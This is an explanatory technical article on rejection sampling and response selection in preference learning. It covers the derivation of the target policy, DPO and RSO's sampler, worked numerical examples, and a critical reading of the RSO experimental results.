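# Rejection sampling and response selection for sample-efficient preference learning

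## What preference learning trains on, and what counts as a sample

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as whether a summary picks out the right points. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Responses are cheaper, because a model can generate as many as the computing budget allows and a second model can score them. Rejection sampling and response selection take advantage of this by generating many responses, scoring them, and training on a chosen few.

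The two main examples are Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), which *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* introduced (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), and Reward rAnked FineTuning, which *RAFT* introduced (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). Researchers often call such methods "sample-efficient", but the term is ambiguous. A sample may be a human label, a generated response or a training example, and a method can use fewer of one while using more of another.

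### Policies, comparisons and reward models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, follow the usual practice of calling the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

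Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model so that those responses become more probable. The result is the reference policy, π_ref, and later training keeps the model close to it.

A labeller then compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents using comparisons instead of absolute scores as the central idea of the approach. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written model answers. Even so, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that in medical assistance each label may need expert knowledge and careful thought.

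To turn choices into numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and a labeller prefers y1 to y2 with probability

P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Lambert (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences matter, so adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. Comparisons within prompts therefore cannot determine how reward levels compare across prompts. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another does not by itself mean that the first response is better.

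A reward model estimates r from such data. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output with a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the human comparisons, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. The reward models trained by Liu and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues agreed with held-out human choices on roughly 70 to 75% of pairs. Even a perfect reward model would disagree with some choices, because under Bradley–Terry a labeller picks the lower-reward response 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1.

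### The objective and the target policy

The obvious next step would be to train the policy to score as high as possible on the reward model. That goes wrong in two ways, according to Rafailov and colleagues: the policy drifts to responses unlike those on which the reward model is accurate, and it can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore charges a price for leaving the reference policy. Developers look for the policy π that maximises

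E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

again averaged over responses from π. In plain words, it measures how much more probable the new policy's responses have become, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the rest has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. If π produces a response that π_ref could never produce, the divergence is infinite, which is why Dong and colleagues favour this form of penalty: it keeps the new model from generating what the initial model would not. The number β sets the price.

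The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, putting both terms under the same average gives

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −β·E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)))].

The expression under π on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible responses, and define

π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

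The objective then equals −β·KL(π‖π_target) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is π_target itself, the target policy. (The argument assumes that the model can represent any distribution at all, which a real network can do only approximately.)

The formula reweights the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B a probability of 0.1, and B's reward is higher by 1. The target policy then gives B a probability of 0.23 with β = 1, 0.45 with β = 0.5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. As β grows, the target policy returns to the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward, so a smaller β relies more on the reward model being right.

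Nobody can compute the formula's Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. The classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead approaches the target policy through many small updates, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation. Dong and colleagues note that this typically means holding four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a "critic" that predicts future reward.

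### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of Z(x) by algebra. Taking logarithms in the formula for the target policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_target(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

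P(y1 beats y2) = σ(β log(π_target(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π_target(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x))).

The unknown target policy now appears in a formula for something that labellers have observed. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and minimises, over the preference pairs,

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

This is the loss of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Training doesn't require a separate reward model or generating responses along the way.

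The formula holds for any two responses, so it doesn't specify which pairs to train on. The choice would hardly matter with unlimited pairs of every kind, but a limited set may poorly represent the responses that a good policy would produce, which is a problem of coverage. Liu and colleagues object to DPO on these grounds. They argue that to estimate the target policy well, one should fit pairs drawn from that policy, whereas the DPO experiments used human comparisons of responses from other policies. RSO is their attempt to obtain pairs from the target policy.

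### Three kinds of efficiency

Label efficiency means reaching a given quality with fewer human labels, generation efficiency with fewer generated responses, and training efficiency with fewer training steps. In the simplest scheme, a model writes two responses, a person compares them, and the pair is used in training once, so the three efficiencies rise and fall together. When responses are selected, a gain in one no longer implies a gain in the others.

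In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 different language models each write a response to every prompt. A reward model estimates each response's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a rule then picks two responses for annotation. The team proposes two rules that look for pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules did better on average across four benchmarks than models fine-tuned on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. The rules therefore reduced both the number of labels and the number of training pairs by a factor of six or more.

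The method needed fewer annotated pairs but more generated responses. At 30 responses per prompt, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs require 150,000 to 300,000 responses, while 60,000 random pairs need only 120,000. Melikidze and colleagues say their gains are mainly in annotation, not generation. They used a large language model instead of human annotators to keep the comparison affordable, so the experiment measures the saving in human labels only indirectly.

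A method can generate more responses per label and still generate fewer in total. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Its method generates 16 responses per prompt and selects the pair whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome, while the ordinary version generates two. Counting only the responses generated for comparison, the new method used at most 320,000 and ordinary RLHF used 400,000. Here too, the "human" choices came from a simulator, a large reward model trained on real human feedback.

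RSO and RAFT use human comparisons to train a reward model, then use that model instead of people to judge responses. A preference label from a reward model is called a pseudo-label, and producing one takes little computation. In the main RSO experiments, Liu and colleagues generated 64 responses per prompt and kept 8. The other 56 took computing time but required no human labels.

### Two procedures called rejection sampling

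In statistics, rejection sampling is a procedure for drawing from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly. It takes draws from an easier distribution, the proposal, and accepts or rejects each one at random. The chance of acceptance is proportional to the ratio of the target probability to the proposal probability, scaled so that it never exceeds one. The accepted draws follow the target distribution exactly.

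In the example with responses A and B, the target policy at β = 0.5 gives B a probability of 0.45, while the reference policy gives it 0.1. Rejection sampling accepts every B and about 13.5% of the A's. Out of 1,000 draws from the reference policy, it keeps on average 100 B's and 122 A's, so B makes up 45% of the accepted samples, matching the target policy. The acceptance rate, which is the expected share of draws accepted, is 22%.

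Papers on language models often use "rejection sampling" to mean generating K responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is simpler than the statistical procedure of that name. Lambert traces the name to that procedure, with the reward model as the filter and the current model as the proposal. Liu and colleagues point out that well-known RLHF papers, including the one on Meta's Llama 2, use the term this way or for a variant that keeps the top few responses. The plainer name is best-of-K. It can be used to answer users without any training, or to choose training data.

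The two procedures give different results. Best-of-K returns B whenever B is among the K draws, which happens 57% of the time with K = 8 and 99.9% of the time with K = 64. These percentages would be the same whether B's reward advantage were 0.01 or 1. In the statistical procedure, the size of the advantage affects the result, and β controls how strongly. The two procedures agree in the limit as β goes to zero, where Liu and colleagues show that only the highest-reward response survives.

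From here on, "statistical rejection sampling" always means the random accept-or-reject procedure, and "best-of-K" always means keeping the top scorer.

### Where each method intervenes

All these methods fit a pipeline of four steps: generate responses, score them, select or weight them, and train. DPO changes the last step, replacing reinforcement learning with a logistic loss. RSO mainly changes the third, using statistical rejection sampling to choose the responses that form its pairs. RAFT also changes the third step, using best-of-K selection, but then trains on the selected responses with ordinary fine-tuning and repeats the process with the improved model.

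| Method | Generate | Score | Select or weight | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, as usually run | Uses existing responses | Human comparisons | Keeps all pairs | Logistic loss on pairs |
| RSO | 64 per prompt, from the reference policy | Reward model | Statistical rejection sampling keeps 8 | Loss on pseudo-labelled pairs |
| RAFT | K per prompt, from the current policy | Reward model | Best-of-K | Supervised fine-tuning, then repeat |
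| ActiveUltraFeedback | One from each of 30 models | Reward model with uncertainty | Two responses go to the annotator | DPO or a new reward model |

Winata and colleagues class RAFT as an online method because it collects fresh responses from the model as it changes, and RSO as an offline method because it draws all its responses from a fixed starting model, as the first column shows.

The methods also differ in whether they select responses before or after annotation. ActiveUltraFeedback selects before, so choosing better pairs directly reduces the number of labels needed. RSO and RAFT select after people have labelled the comparisons and the reward model has been trained, so they can save human labels only indirectly, by training a better policy from the existing comparisons.

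## How RSO draws responses from the target policy

RSO needs responses distributed according to the target policy, but no model yet generates them directly. It therefore draws candidates from the reference policy and uses statistical rejection sampling to choose which to keep. Liu and colleagues derived a form of the acceptance test that requires neither the normalising sum Z(x) nor the probability of any response.

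### Scoring a single response

The test needs one reward per response, but the model that Liu and colleagues trained on human comparisons takes responses in pairs. This model is a T5-XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and two responses, labelled A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. The probability it gives to "A" is an estimate, ρ(x,y1,y2), of the chance that a labeller would prefer the first response. Such a model can learn to favour a position instead of a text, so the team randomly swapped the order of the responses and changed the preference labels to match.

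To score a single response, they compare it with a baseline response y_b and set the baseline's reward to zero. This is harmless, because only differences in reward matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y then beats the baseline with probability σ(r(x,y)), and inverting the logistic function gives

r(x,y) = logit(ρ(x,y,y_b)), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

A response that beats the baseline half the time scores 0, and one that wins 88% of the time scores about 2.

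The baseline is a random response from the reference policy. If the ranking model fit Bradley–Terry exactly, the choice of baseline wouldn't matter, because changing it would shift every score for that prompt by the same amount. A trained model may not fit exactly, so changing the baseline may change which of two candidates scores higher. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues mention comparing the candidates with one another and fitting a single set of scores to all the results, but they leave this to future work. With 64 candidates, comparing every pair would take 2,016 comparisons, while their method takes 63.

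### The acceptance probability

Dividing the formula for the target policy by π_ref(y|x) gives the ratio on which acceptance depends:

π_target(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Let M be the largest value that this ratio takes. It belongs to the response with the highest reward, r_max, so M = exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). The sampler accepts each response with a probability equal to its own ratio divided by M:

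π_target(y|x) / (M·π_ref(y|x)) = exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β).

Z(x) cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The reference probability π_ref(y|x) also cancels, and it is already reflected in how often each response appears among the candidates. The sampler draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepts the response if u is below the exponential.

Because the rewards are logits, the acceptance probability equals the ratio of the candidate's odds of beating the baseline to the best response's odds, raised to the power 1/β. In the main RSO experiments, β = 0.5, so the ratio is squared. Suppose the best response beats the baseline with probability 99.9% and another does so with probability 99%. Their odds are 999 and 99, so the sampler accepts the weaker one only about 1% of the time, even though the ranking model's outputs differ by less than one percentage point. A model trained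 on noisy human choices may not estimate such small gaps well.

The only remaining unknown is r_max. As the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* explains, any bound above the true maximum still gives the right distribution, but the sampler rejects more candidates than necessary. Underestimating r_max causes what *Uniform Race* (Shin, Jun and Pang, 2026) calls clipping. A response whose reward exceeds the assumed maximum would need an acceptance probability above one, so the sampler treats its reward as equal to the assumed maximum and draws the best responses too rarely.

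### Theorem 1

Liu and colleagues state the sampler's guarantee as their Theorem 1. As the number of candidates goes to infinity, the algorithm can generate any requested number of distinct responses from the target policy, with an expected acceptance rate of

E[exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β)],

where the average is over responses from the reference policy and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted.

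Accepted responses follow the target policy. The probability that the reference policy generates y and that y then passes the test is π_ref(y|x) × π_target(y|x)/(M·π_ref(y|x)), which simplifies to π_target(y|x)/M. Summing this over all responses gives the acceptance rate, 1/M, because the target probabilities sum to one. Dividing the probability for y by the acceptance rate gives π_target(y|x), the probability that an accepted response is y.

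The responses in the theorem are "distinct" because the sampler excludes each accepted response from later draws. The next response therefore follows the target policy with the accepted ones removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. This change has little effect for long texts, where even the most likely response may have a tiny probability, but it can have a large effect for short answers.

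### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy can give only four responses to a prompt, all equally likely, with rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. At β = 0.5 the sampler accepts the best response with probability exp(0) = 1. It accepts the others with probabilities exp(−1) = 0.37, exp(−2) = 0.14 and exp(−4) = 0.02. The four probabilities add up to 1.52, and dividing each by this total gives each response's share of the accepted responses: 66%, 24%, 9% and 1%.

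The target formula gives the same shares directly. The values of exp(r/0.5) are 54.6, 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 83.1, and 54.6 is 66% of that. This calculation is possible only because there are just four responses to add up, while the sampler gets the same shares without computing the sum.

| Reward | Accepted, β = 5 | Share, β = 5 | Accepted, β = 0.5 | Share, β = 0.5 | Accepted, β = 0.05 | Share, β = 0.05 |
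|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 1 | 66% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 27% | 0.37 | 24% | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 24% | 0.14 | 9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 20% | 0.02 | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

As β falls from 5 to 0.5 to 0.05, the acceptance rate falls from 85% to 38% to 25%, and the average reward of the accepted responses rises from 1.23 to 1.77 to almost exactly 2. The reference policy's average reward is 1.13. The acceptance rate cannot fall below 25% in this example because a quarter of all draws are the best response, which is always accepted. A real model may write its best response far less often, and acceptance rates can then be very low.

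If the sampler at β = 0.5 wrongly took 1.5 as the maximum reward, clipping would give the best response an acceptance probability of 1, the same as the second best. Each would then make up 41% of the accepted responses, instead of 66% and 24%.

For very large β the sampler accepts every response, and as β approaches zero it accepts only the best one. If the sampler then removes that response, finds the new maximum and repeats until it has k responses, it collects the top k. Liu and colleagues therefore claim that the "rejection sampling" of earlier RLHF papers is a special case of their method. In practice they choose β by validation.

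### The practical procedure

In theory, the sampler draws responses one at a time, without limit, and uses the highest reward that any response could have. In practice, Liu and colleagues generate 64 candidates per prompt, score them all, and select 8.

1. Find the highest reward among the remaining candidates.
2. Go through the candidates one by one. For each, draw u and accept the candidate if u < exp((r − r_max)/β), with the maximum from step 1.
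3. Stop as soon as there are 8 accepted responses. Otherwise remove the accepted ones and return to step 1.

The candidate with the highest remaining reward always passes, so every completed round yields at least one response and the procedure needs at most eight rounds. Liu and colleagues present removing accepted responses and recalculating the maximum as a gain in efficiency. A sampler with a fixed bound, by contrast, can reject every candidate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses such a sampler with bound M and N candidates. Part of the sampler's error comes from clipping and shrinks as M grows, while another part comes from rejecting every candidate and grows with M. Shin and colleagues give the second part as roughly exp(−N/M), which with 64 candidates is 0.002 for M = 10 and 0.53 for M = 100.

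At large β, the sampler accepts each candidate it reaches, so it stops once it has eight distinct ones. These are an ordinary sample from the reference policy without repeats, and the other 56 candidates go unused.

The team also departed from the theory in how it generated the candidates. It sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more probable, and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The candidates therefore come from a narrower distribution than π_ref. The acceptance test does not correct for this, because π_ref cancels out of it only if the candidates are sampled from π_ref. Even with an unlimited pool, the accepted responses would follow the narrower distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), and a response that needs a token outside the top 40 could never appear.

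### Why the pool must be large

Step 1 uses the highest reward in the pool as its estimate of the maximum. If the best possible response is missing, the estimate is too low, and the sampler accepts weaker candidates too often. In the four-response example, if the pool contained only the responses with rewards 1 and 0, the estimated maximum would be 1, and the sampler would accept the response with reward 1 every time instead of 14% of the time. Theorem 1 requires the pool to grow without limit so that no responses are missing.

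Long before RSO, Caffo, Booth and Davison (2002) studied this substitution in *Empirical supremum rejection sampling*, replacing the true maximum ratio with the largest one seen so far. The only error their sampler can make is to accept a candidate that the exact method would reject. They proved that these errors eventually stop when the possible outcomes are discrete, as texts are, because the two methods are identical once the outcome with the largest ratio has appeared.

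How soon that happens depends on the proposal. Caffo and colleagues tried two proposals on a problem with one continuous unknown. With a proposal close to the target, the share of wrong decisions averaged 10% in runs of two candidates, 3% in runs of ten, and almost zero in runs of 100. With a poor proposal, for which the exact method accepts only 2% of candidates, the figures were 77%, 33% and 7%. They concluded that the substitution is safe for generating a large sample from one distribution, but not for generating a single draw. RSO is between these two cases but closer to the single draw, because each prompt has its own target policy and its own maximum, which must be estimated from that prompt's 64 candidates alone.

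The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a case that Shin and colleagues analyse, where the reference policy is equally likely to produce either of two responses. Suppose that the target policy gives the better one a probability of 75%. A pool of two candidates contains only the worse response a quarter of the time, and the sampler then has to return it. Another quarter of the time the pool contains only the better one, and half the time it contains both. If RSO's rule goes through a mixed pool in random order and keeps one candidate, it returns the worse response with probability 1/6, because that response comes first half the time and then passes the test one time in three. Overall, the sampler returns the better response 67% of the time instead of 75%, which is closer to the reference policy's 50%. Each further candidate cuts the shortfall to a third of its previous size, so with eight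 candidates it is about 0.01 percentage points.

Targets with lower acceptance rates need far more candidates. Shin and colleagues measure error as the largest difference between the sampler's and the target's probabilities for any set of responses. They prove that when a rule returns one response from a pool of N, the lowest achievable error in the worst case is (1 − 1/M)^N, where 1/M is the acceptance rate. At the 38% rate of the four-response example, this error is 2% for a pool of eight. At a 1% rate, it is 53% even for a pool of 64. The worst case occurs when the target policy puts all its probability on a response that the reference policy generates 1% of the time. A pool of 64 lacks that response 53% of the time, and no selection rule can then return it.

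A small β makes the problem worse because it concentrates the target policy on a few responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) quantifies this for a related rule, which picks one of n candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β). When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the target policy to the rule's output is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where sinh grows exponentially. This bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 with 14 candidates at β = 0.5 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1, though fewer may be enough. The bound does not apply directly to RSO, because RSO's rewards have no fixed range and it keeps eight responses instead of one.

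### The effect of never accepting a response twice

RSO can select responses in the wrong proportions even when the pool contains the best response. Suppose one of the 64 candidates has a reward of 5 and the other 63 have a reward of 2. At β = 0.5, reweighting the pool by exp(r/β) would give the outlier 86% of the probability. RSO initially accepts each of the other 63 with probability exp(−6), about 0.0025. It accepts the outlier once, perhaps with none of the others, and removes it. The maximum reward then falls to 2, so RSO accepts every candidate it considers until it has eight responses, and the outlier makes up one eighth of the result.

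Whether this happens depends on the acceptance rate. If the first round accepts clearly more than 12.5% of candidates (8 of 64), it fills all eight places and there are no later rounds. At a rate of 38%, for example, the sampler would have its eight responses after about 21 candidates. If the rate is well below 12.5%, most of the selected responses come from later rounds with a lower maximum, and they are more ordinary than those the target policy would produce. The sampler then favours high rewards less strongly than the nominal β implies. Liu and colleagues chose β = 0.5 by validation with 64 candidates and 8 places, so that value may partly reflect those numbers, and someone using a different pool size would have reason to tune it again.

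Duplicates in the pool have the opposite effect. The published code stores the candidates in a Python dictionary, which merges identical texts into a single entry. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the target policy at β = 0.5 gives B a probability of 0.45. Among 64 draws there will usually be about six B's and 58 A's, but the dictionary holds one of each, which discards the information about how often the reference policy writes each response. A sampler that keeps one response would then return B about 88% of the time, nearly double the target. Summaries and dialogue replies of several sentences seldom repeat word for word, so this probably had little effect on the RSO experiments. It would be a problem for multiple-choice questions or short numerical answers.

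### Sampling without a maximum

Shin and colleagues propose a rule that needs no estimate of r_max. For each candidate, the sampler draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and divides exp(r/β) by U. It then returns the candidate with the highest result. They prove that the rule's error never exceeds that of picking candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and that it meets the worst-case limit of (1 − 1/M)^N without being given M. The rule returns a single response, so it would have to be extended to supply the eight that RSO uses.

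They tested it on grade-school mathematics problems, with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and rewards from a separate reward model. The target was a reward-weighted policy of the kind RSO aims at. The new rule came about as close to the target as rejection sampling given the true maximum, and closer than picking responses in proportion to exp(r/β). The practical difference was sometimes small. On one problem with β = 0.15, all the rules gave correct answers about as often as the target policy once the pool was large, although some rules' response distributions still differed measurably from the target.

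## How RSO forms training pairs, and what its experiments found

The sampler accepts eight responses per prompt but does not rank them. RSO pairs them, uses the ranking model to label the better response in each pair, and trains the policy on these pairs with a loss close to DPO's.

### From accepted responses to labelled pairs

Liu and colleagues split the eight responses into four pairs and label each pair with the ranking model that scored the candidates. The response the model picks becomes y_w and the other y_l. Labeling takes four comparisons per prompt, on top of the 63 for scoring. Because the model compares the two responses directly, without the baseline, the label can contradict their scores if the model does not fit Bradley–Terry exactly.

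The team calls this scheme first-round ranking, after the first round of a knockout tournament. A full tournament also pairs the four winners with each other, then the two that remain, which gives seven pairs instead of four. The best response appears in three of those pairs, and the later pairs compare one good response with another.

### The logistic and hinge losses

All the losses that keep the reference policy in view depend on one quantity per pair:

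h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

It measures how far training has shifted probability from the loser to the winner, and it is zero when training starts. RSO's logistic loss is

−log σ(γh),

which is the DPO loss with γ in place of β. Liu and colleagues describe it as a logistic regression that predicts which response wins, with a fixed slope γ and no intercept. Ordinary logistic regression takes the inputs as given and fits the slope. Here the slope stays fixed and training changes h, by changing the policy.

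The alternative comes from Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), an earlier method that also trains on pairs without reinforcement learning. Its hinge loss, in the notation of Liu and colleagues, is

max(0, 1 − γ[log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)]).

Support vector machines, a family of classifiers, use the same kind of loss. It falls linearly until the winner is ahead by a set margin, here 1/γ, then stays at zero, so a pair that has reached the margin no longer affects training. With the logistic loss, every pair continues to affect training, but the effect shrinks as h grows.

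With γ = 0.05, the value in the main experiments, the margin is 20, which corresponds to a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The policy can reach it through much smaller changes to each token's probability, because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens. If both responses have 40 tokens, it is enough to make each of the winner's tokens 28% more probable and each of the loser's 22% less probable. At that point the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to h is still 54% of its initial size.

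SLiC's loss leaves out the reference policy. Longer texts usually have lower total probability, so a long winner tends to start with a lower probability than a short loser, and the policy has to change more to reach the margin. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a normalised hinge loss, max(0, 1 − γh), in which every pair starts with the same loss. The original SLiC added a term that rewards the policy for keeping its fine-tuning texts probable. The team dropped this term after finding that weights from 0 to 500 changed the win rate little, from 67.3% to 67.8%.

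### Why γ is separate from β

DPO uses one constant, β, both to define the target policy and to set the slope of the loss. RSO uses β only to define the target policy and sets the slope with a second constant, γ, which controls how far the policy must move to fit a label. Liu and colleagues recommend a larger γ when the labels are more trustworthy. With β fixed at 0.5, they tried γ at 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, and 0.05 worked best.

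This choice weakens the link to the theory, because the loss has a different optimal policy from the one the sampler approximates. With the logistic loss, a policy that fitted the ranking model's probabilities perfectly would be proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/γ). At γ = 0.05, this distribution is much sharper than the one the sampler approximates at β = 0.5. In the earlier four-response example, the best response would get over 99.9% of the probability instead of 66%. In practice, training stops well short of a perfect fit, and the team keeps the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to the ranking model.

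RSO with the logistic loss is DPO on different data, apart from the value of the constant. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025), which reduces training objectives to a standard form to find duplicates, puts the two in the same class. Any advantage RSO has over DPO must therefore come from its training pairs or its tuning.

### The 2023 experiments

The main policy was T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, so the ranking model was about 14 times its size. Both models are small and dated by current standards, so the results are best read as evidence of how the method performed in its original setting.

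One task was to summarise posts from the forum Reddit (the TL;DR dataset), with 117,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 93,000 human comparisons. The other was to reply helpfully in dialogues from Anthropic's HH dataset. For each task, Liu and colleagues trained policies on pairs from three sources:

- existing human comparisons, whose responses came from a mixture of other models;
- eight samples per prompt from the reference policy, all of them used, with labels from the ranking model;
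- eight samples per prompt that RSO selected from 64, with labels from the ranking model.

Training on the human comparisons with the logistic loss is ordinary DPO.

The ranking model is a poor judge of the results because the policies were trained on its labels. The team also trained a separate "gold" reward model, but on the same human comparisons, so it may share some of the ranking model's errors. PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model prompted with a few example judgements, provided a more independent check. It compared each response with the dataset's own text (the fine-tuning summary for TL;DR, the human-preferred reply for HH) eight times, with the order of the two texts swapped in half of the comparisons. The percentages below are win rates according to this AI judge.

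| Task | Loss | Human pairs | Reference samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Logistic | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| TL;DR | Normalised hinge | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| TL;DR | SLiC hinge | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| HH | Logistic | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| HH | Normalised hinge | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| HH | SLiC hinge | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |

RSO samples gave the best result in every row. The AI judge rated SLiC's hinge loss worst on both tasks, although the ranking model gave it the highest win rates on TL;DR.

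### Where the gain comes from

Training on reference samples makes it possible to separate two parts of RSO's advantage over DPO. Switching from human pairs to reference samples changes where the responses and their labels come from, and then switching to RSO samples adds the rejection step.

With the logistic loss on TL;DR, fresh samples with pseudo-labels added 1.3 points and rejection sampling added another 2.8, about two thirds of the total. On HH, fresh samples added 15.6 points and rejection sampling 1.4, or 8% of the total. The gold reward model's results on HH were similar, with the win rate rising from 36.1% to 58.7% with fresh samples and to 59.2% with rejection sampling. A much simpler method, generating eight responses and labeling them with a reward model, would therefore have achieved most of the large improvement on dialogue.

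The rejection step had a more consistent effect, adding between 1.4 and 2.8 points in all six rows, while the effect of fresh samples ranged from 1.3 to 15.6 points.

The table gives one score per setting and no error bars, so it is less clear how far to trust gains of this size. Two of the paper's tables appear to include the same TL;DR run on reference samples, since the ranking model gives it 88.63% in both, but its score from the AI judge is 69.0% in one and 68.5% in the other. Repeating the training can shift results further. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) tested eight rules for selecting or reweighting data in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The selection rule that led after three training runs fell below uniform sampling after twelve, and none of the eight gave a reproducible gain. That experiment did not involve preference pairs, but the differences it failed to reproduce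 were about as large as the smaller ones in the RSO results.

Moving from human pairs to reference samples also changes the responses, the labels and the number of pairs all at once. On TL;DR it changes the prompts too, because the team generated responses to the fine-tuning prompts instead of the prompts from the human comparisons. Four pairs for each of 117,000 prompts make 468,000 pairs, five times the number of human comparisons. Having the ranking model relabel the human pairs, or having people label the new samples, would have shown which change mattered.

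### A larger policy and a new domain

Liu and colleagues repeated the logistic-loss comparison with an 11-billion-parameter policy, the same size as the ranking model. With a smaller policy, any gains might come simply from learning the judgements of a much larger model.

On TL;DR, the win rates were 85.0% for human pairs, 85.7% for reference samples and 86.0% for RSO. On HH, they were 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3%. The paper reports relative improvements over DPO of 1.1% on TL;DR and 33.1% on HH, which correspond to gains of 1.0 and 17.5 percentage points.

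Fresh samples again account for most of the HH gain, though the rejection step now adds 3.5 points instead of 1.4. On TL;DR it adds only 0.35 points, less than the difference between the two scores for what looks like the same run. The HH gain therefore remains without a larger model as the teacher, but the TL;DR gain nearly disappears when the policy is strong.

Another experiment tested the method on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The policy and the ranking model had learned from Reddit data alone, and the team used no existing news summaries or human comparisons of them in training. For the two methods that use fresh samples, the policy generated summaries of news articles and the ranking model labelled them. With the logistic loss, the win rate rose from 37.4% for DPO to 38.6% with reference samples and 39.7% with RSO. The normalised hinge loss gave 33.9%, 40.6% and 42.2%,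 in the same order. DPO never saw a news article because it can train only on prompts with labelled pairs. A ranking model removes that restriction because it can extend human judgements to prompts that nobody has labelled.

### What human raters preferred

Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also compared the three pair sources, using outputs from the 770-million-parameter policies. They saw one response per source, unlabeled and in random order, rated each from 1 to 5, and chose the best. Three people judged each item. The 47 raters completed a median of 16 tasks each.

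| Task, logistic loss | Measure | Human pairs | Reference samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Chosen as best | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| TL;DR | Average rating | 3.84 | 3.74 | 4.02 |
| HH | Chosen as best | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| HH | Average rating | 3.04 | 3.21 | 3.37 |

Raters chose RSO more than twice as often as DPO on both tasks, which is the best evidence that the gains were more than an artefact of automatic judging. (The shares leave out items without a single winner.)

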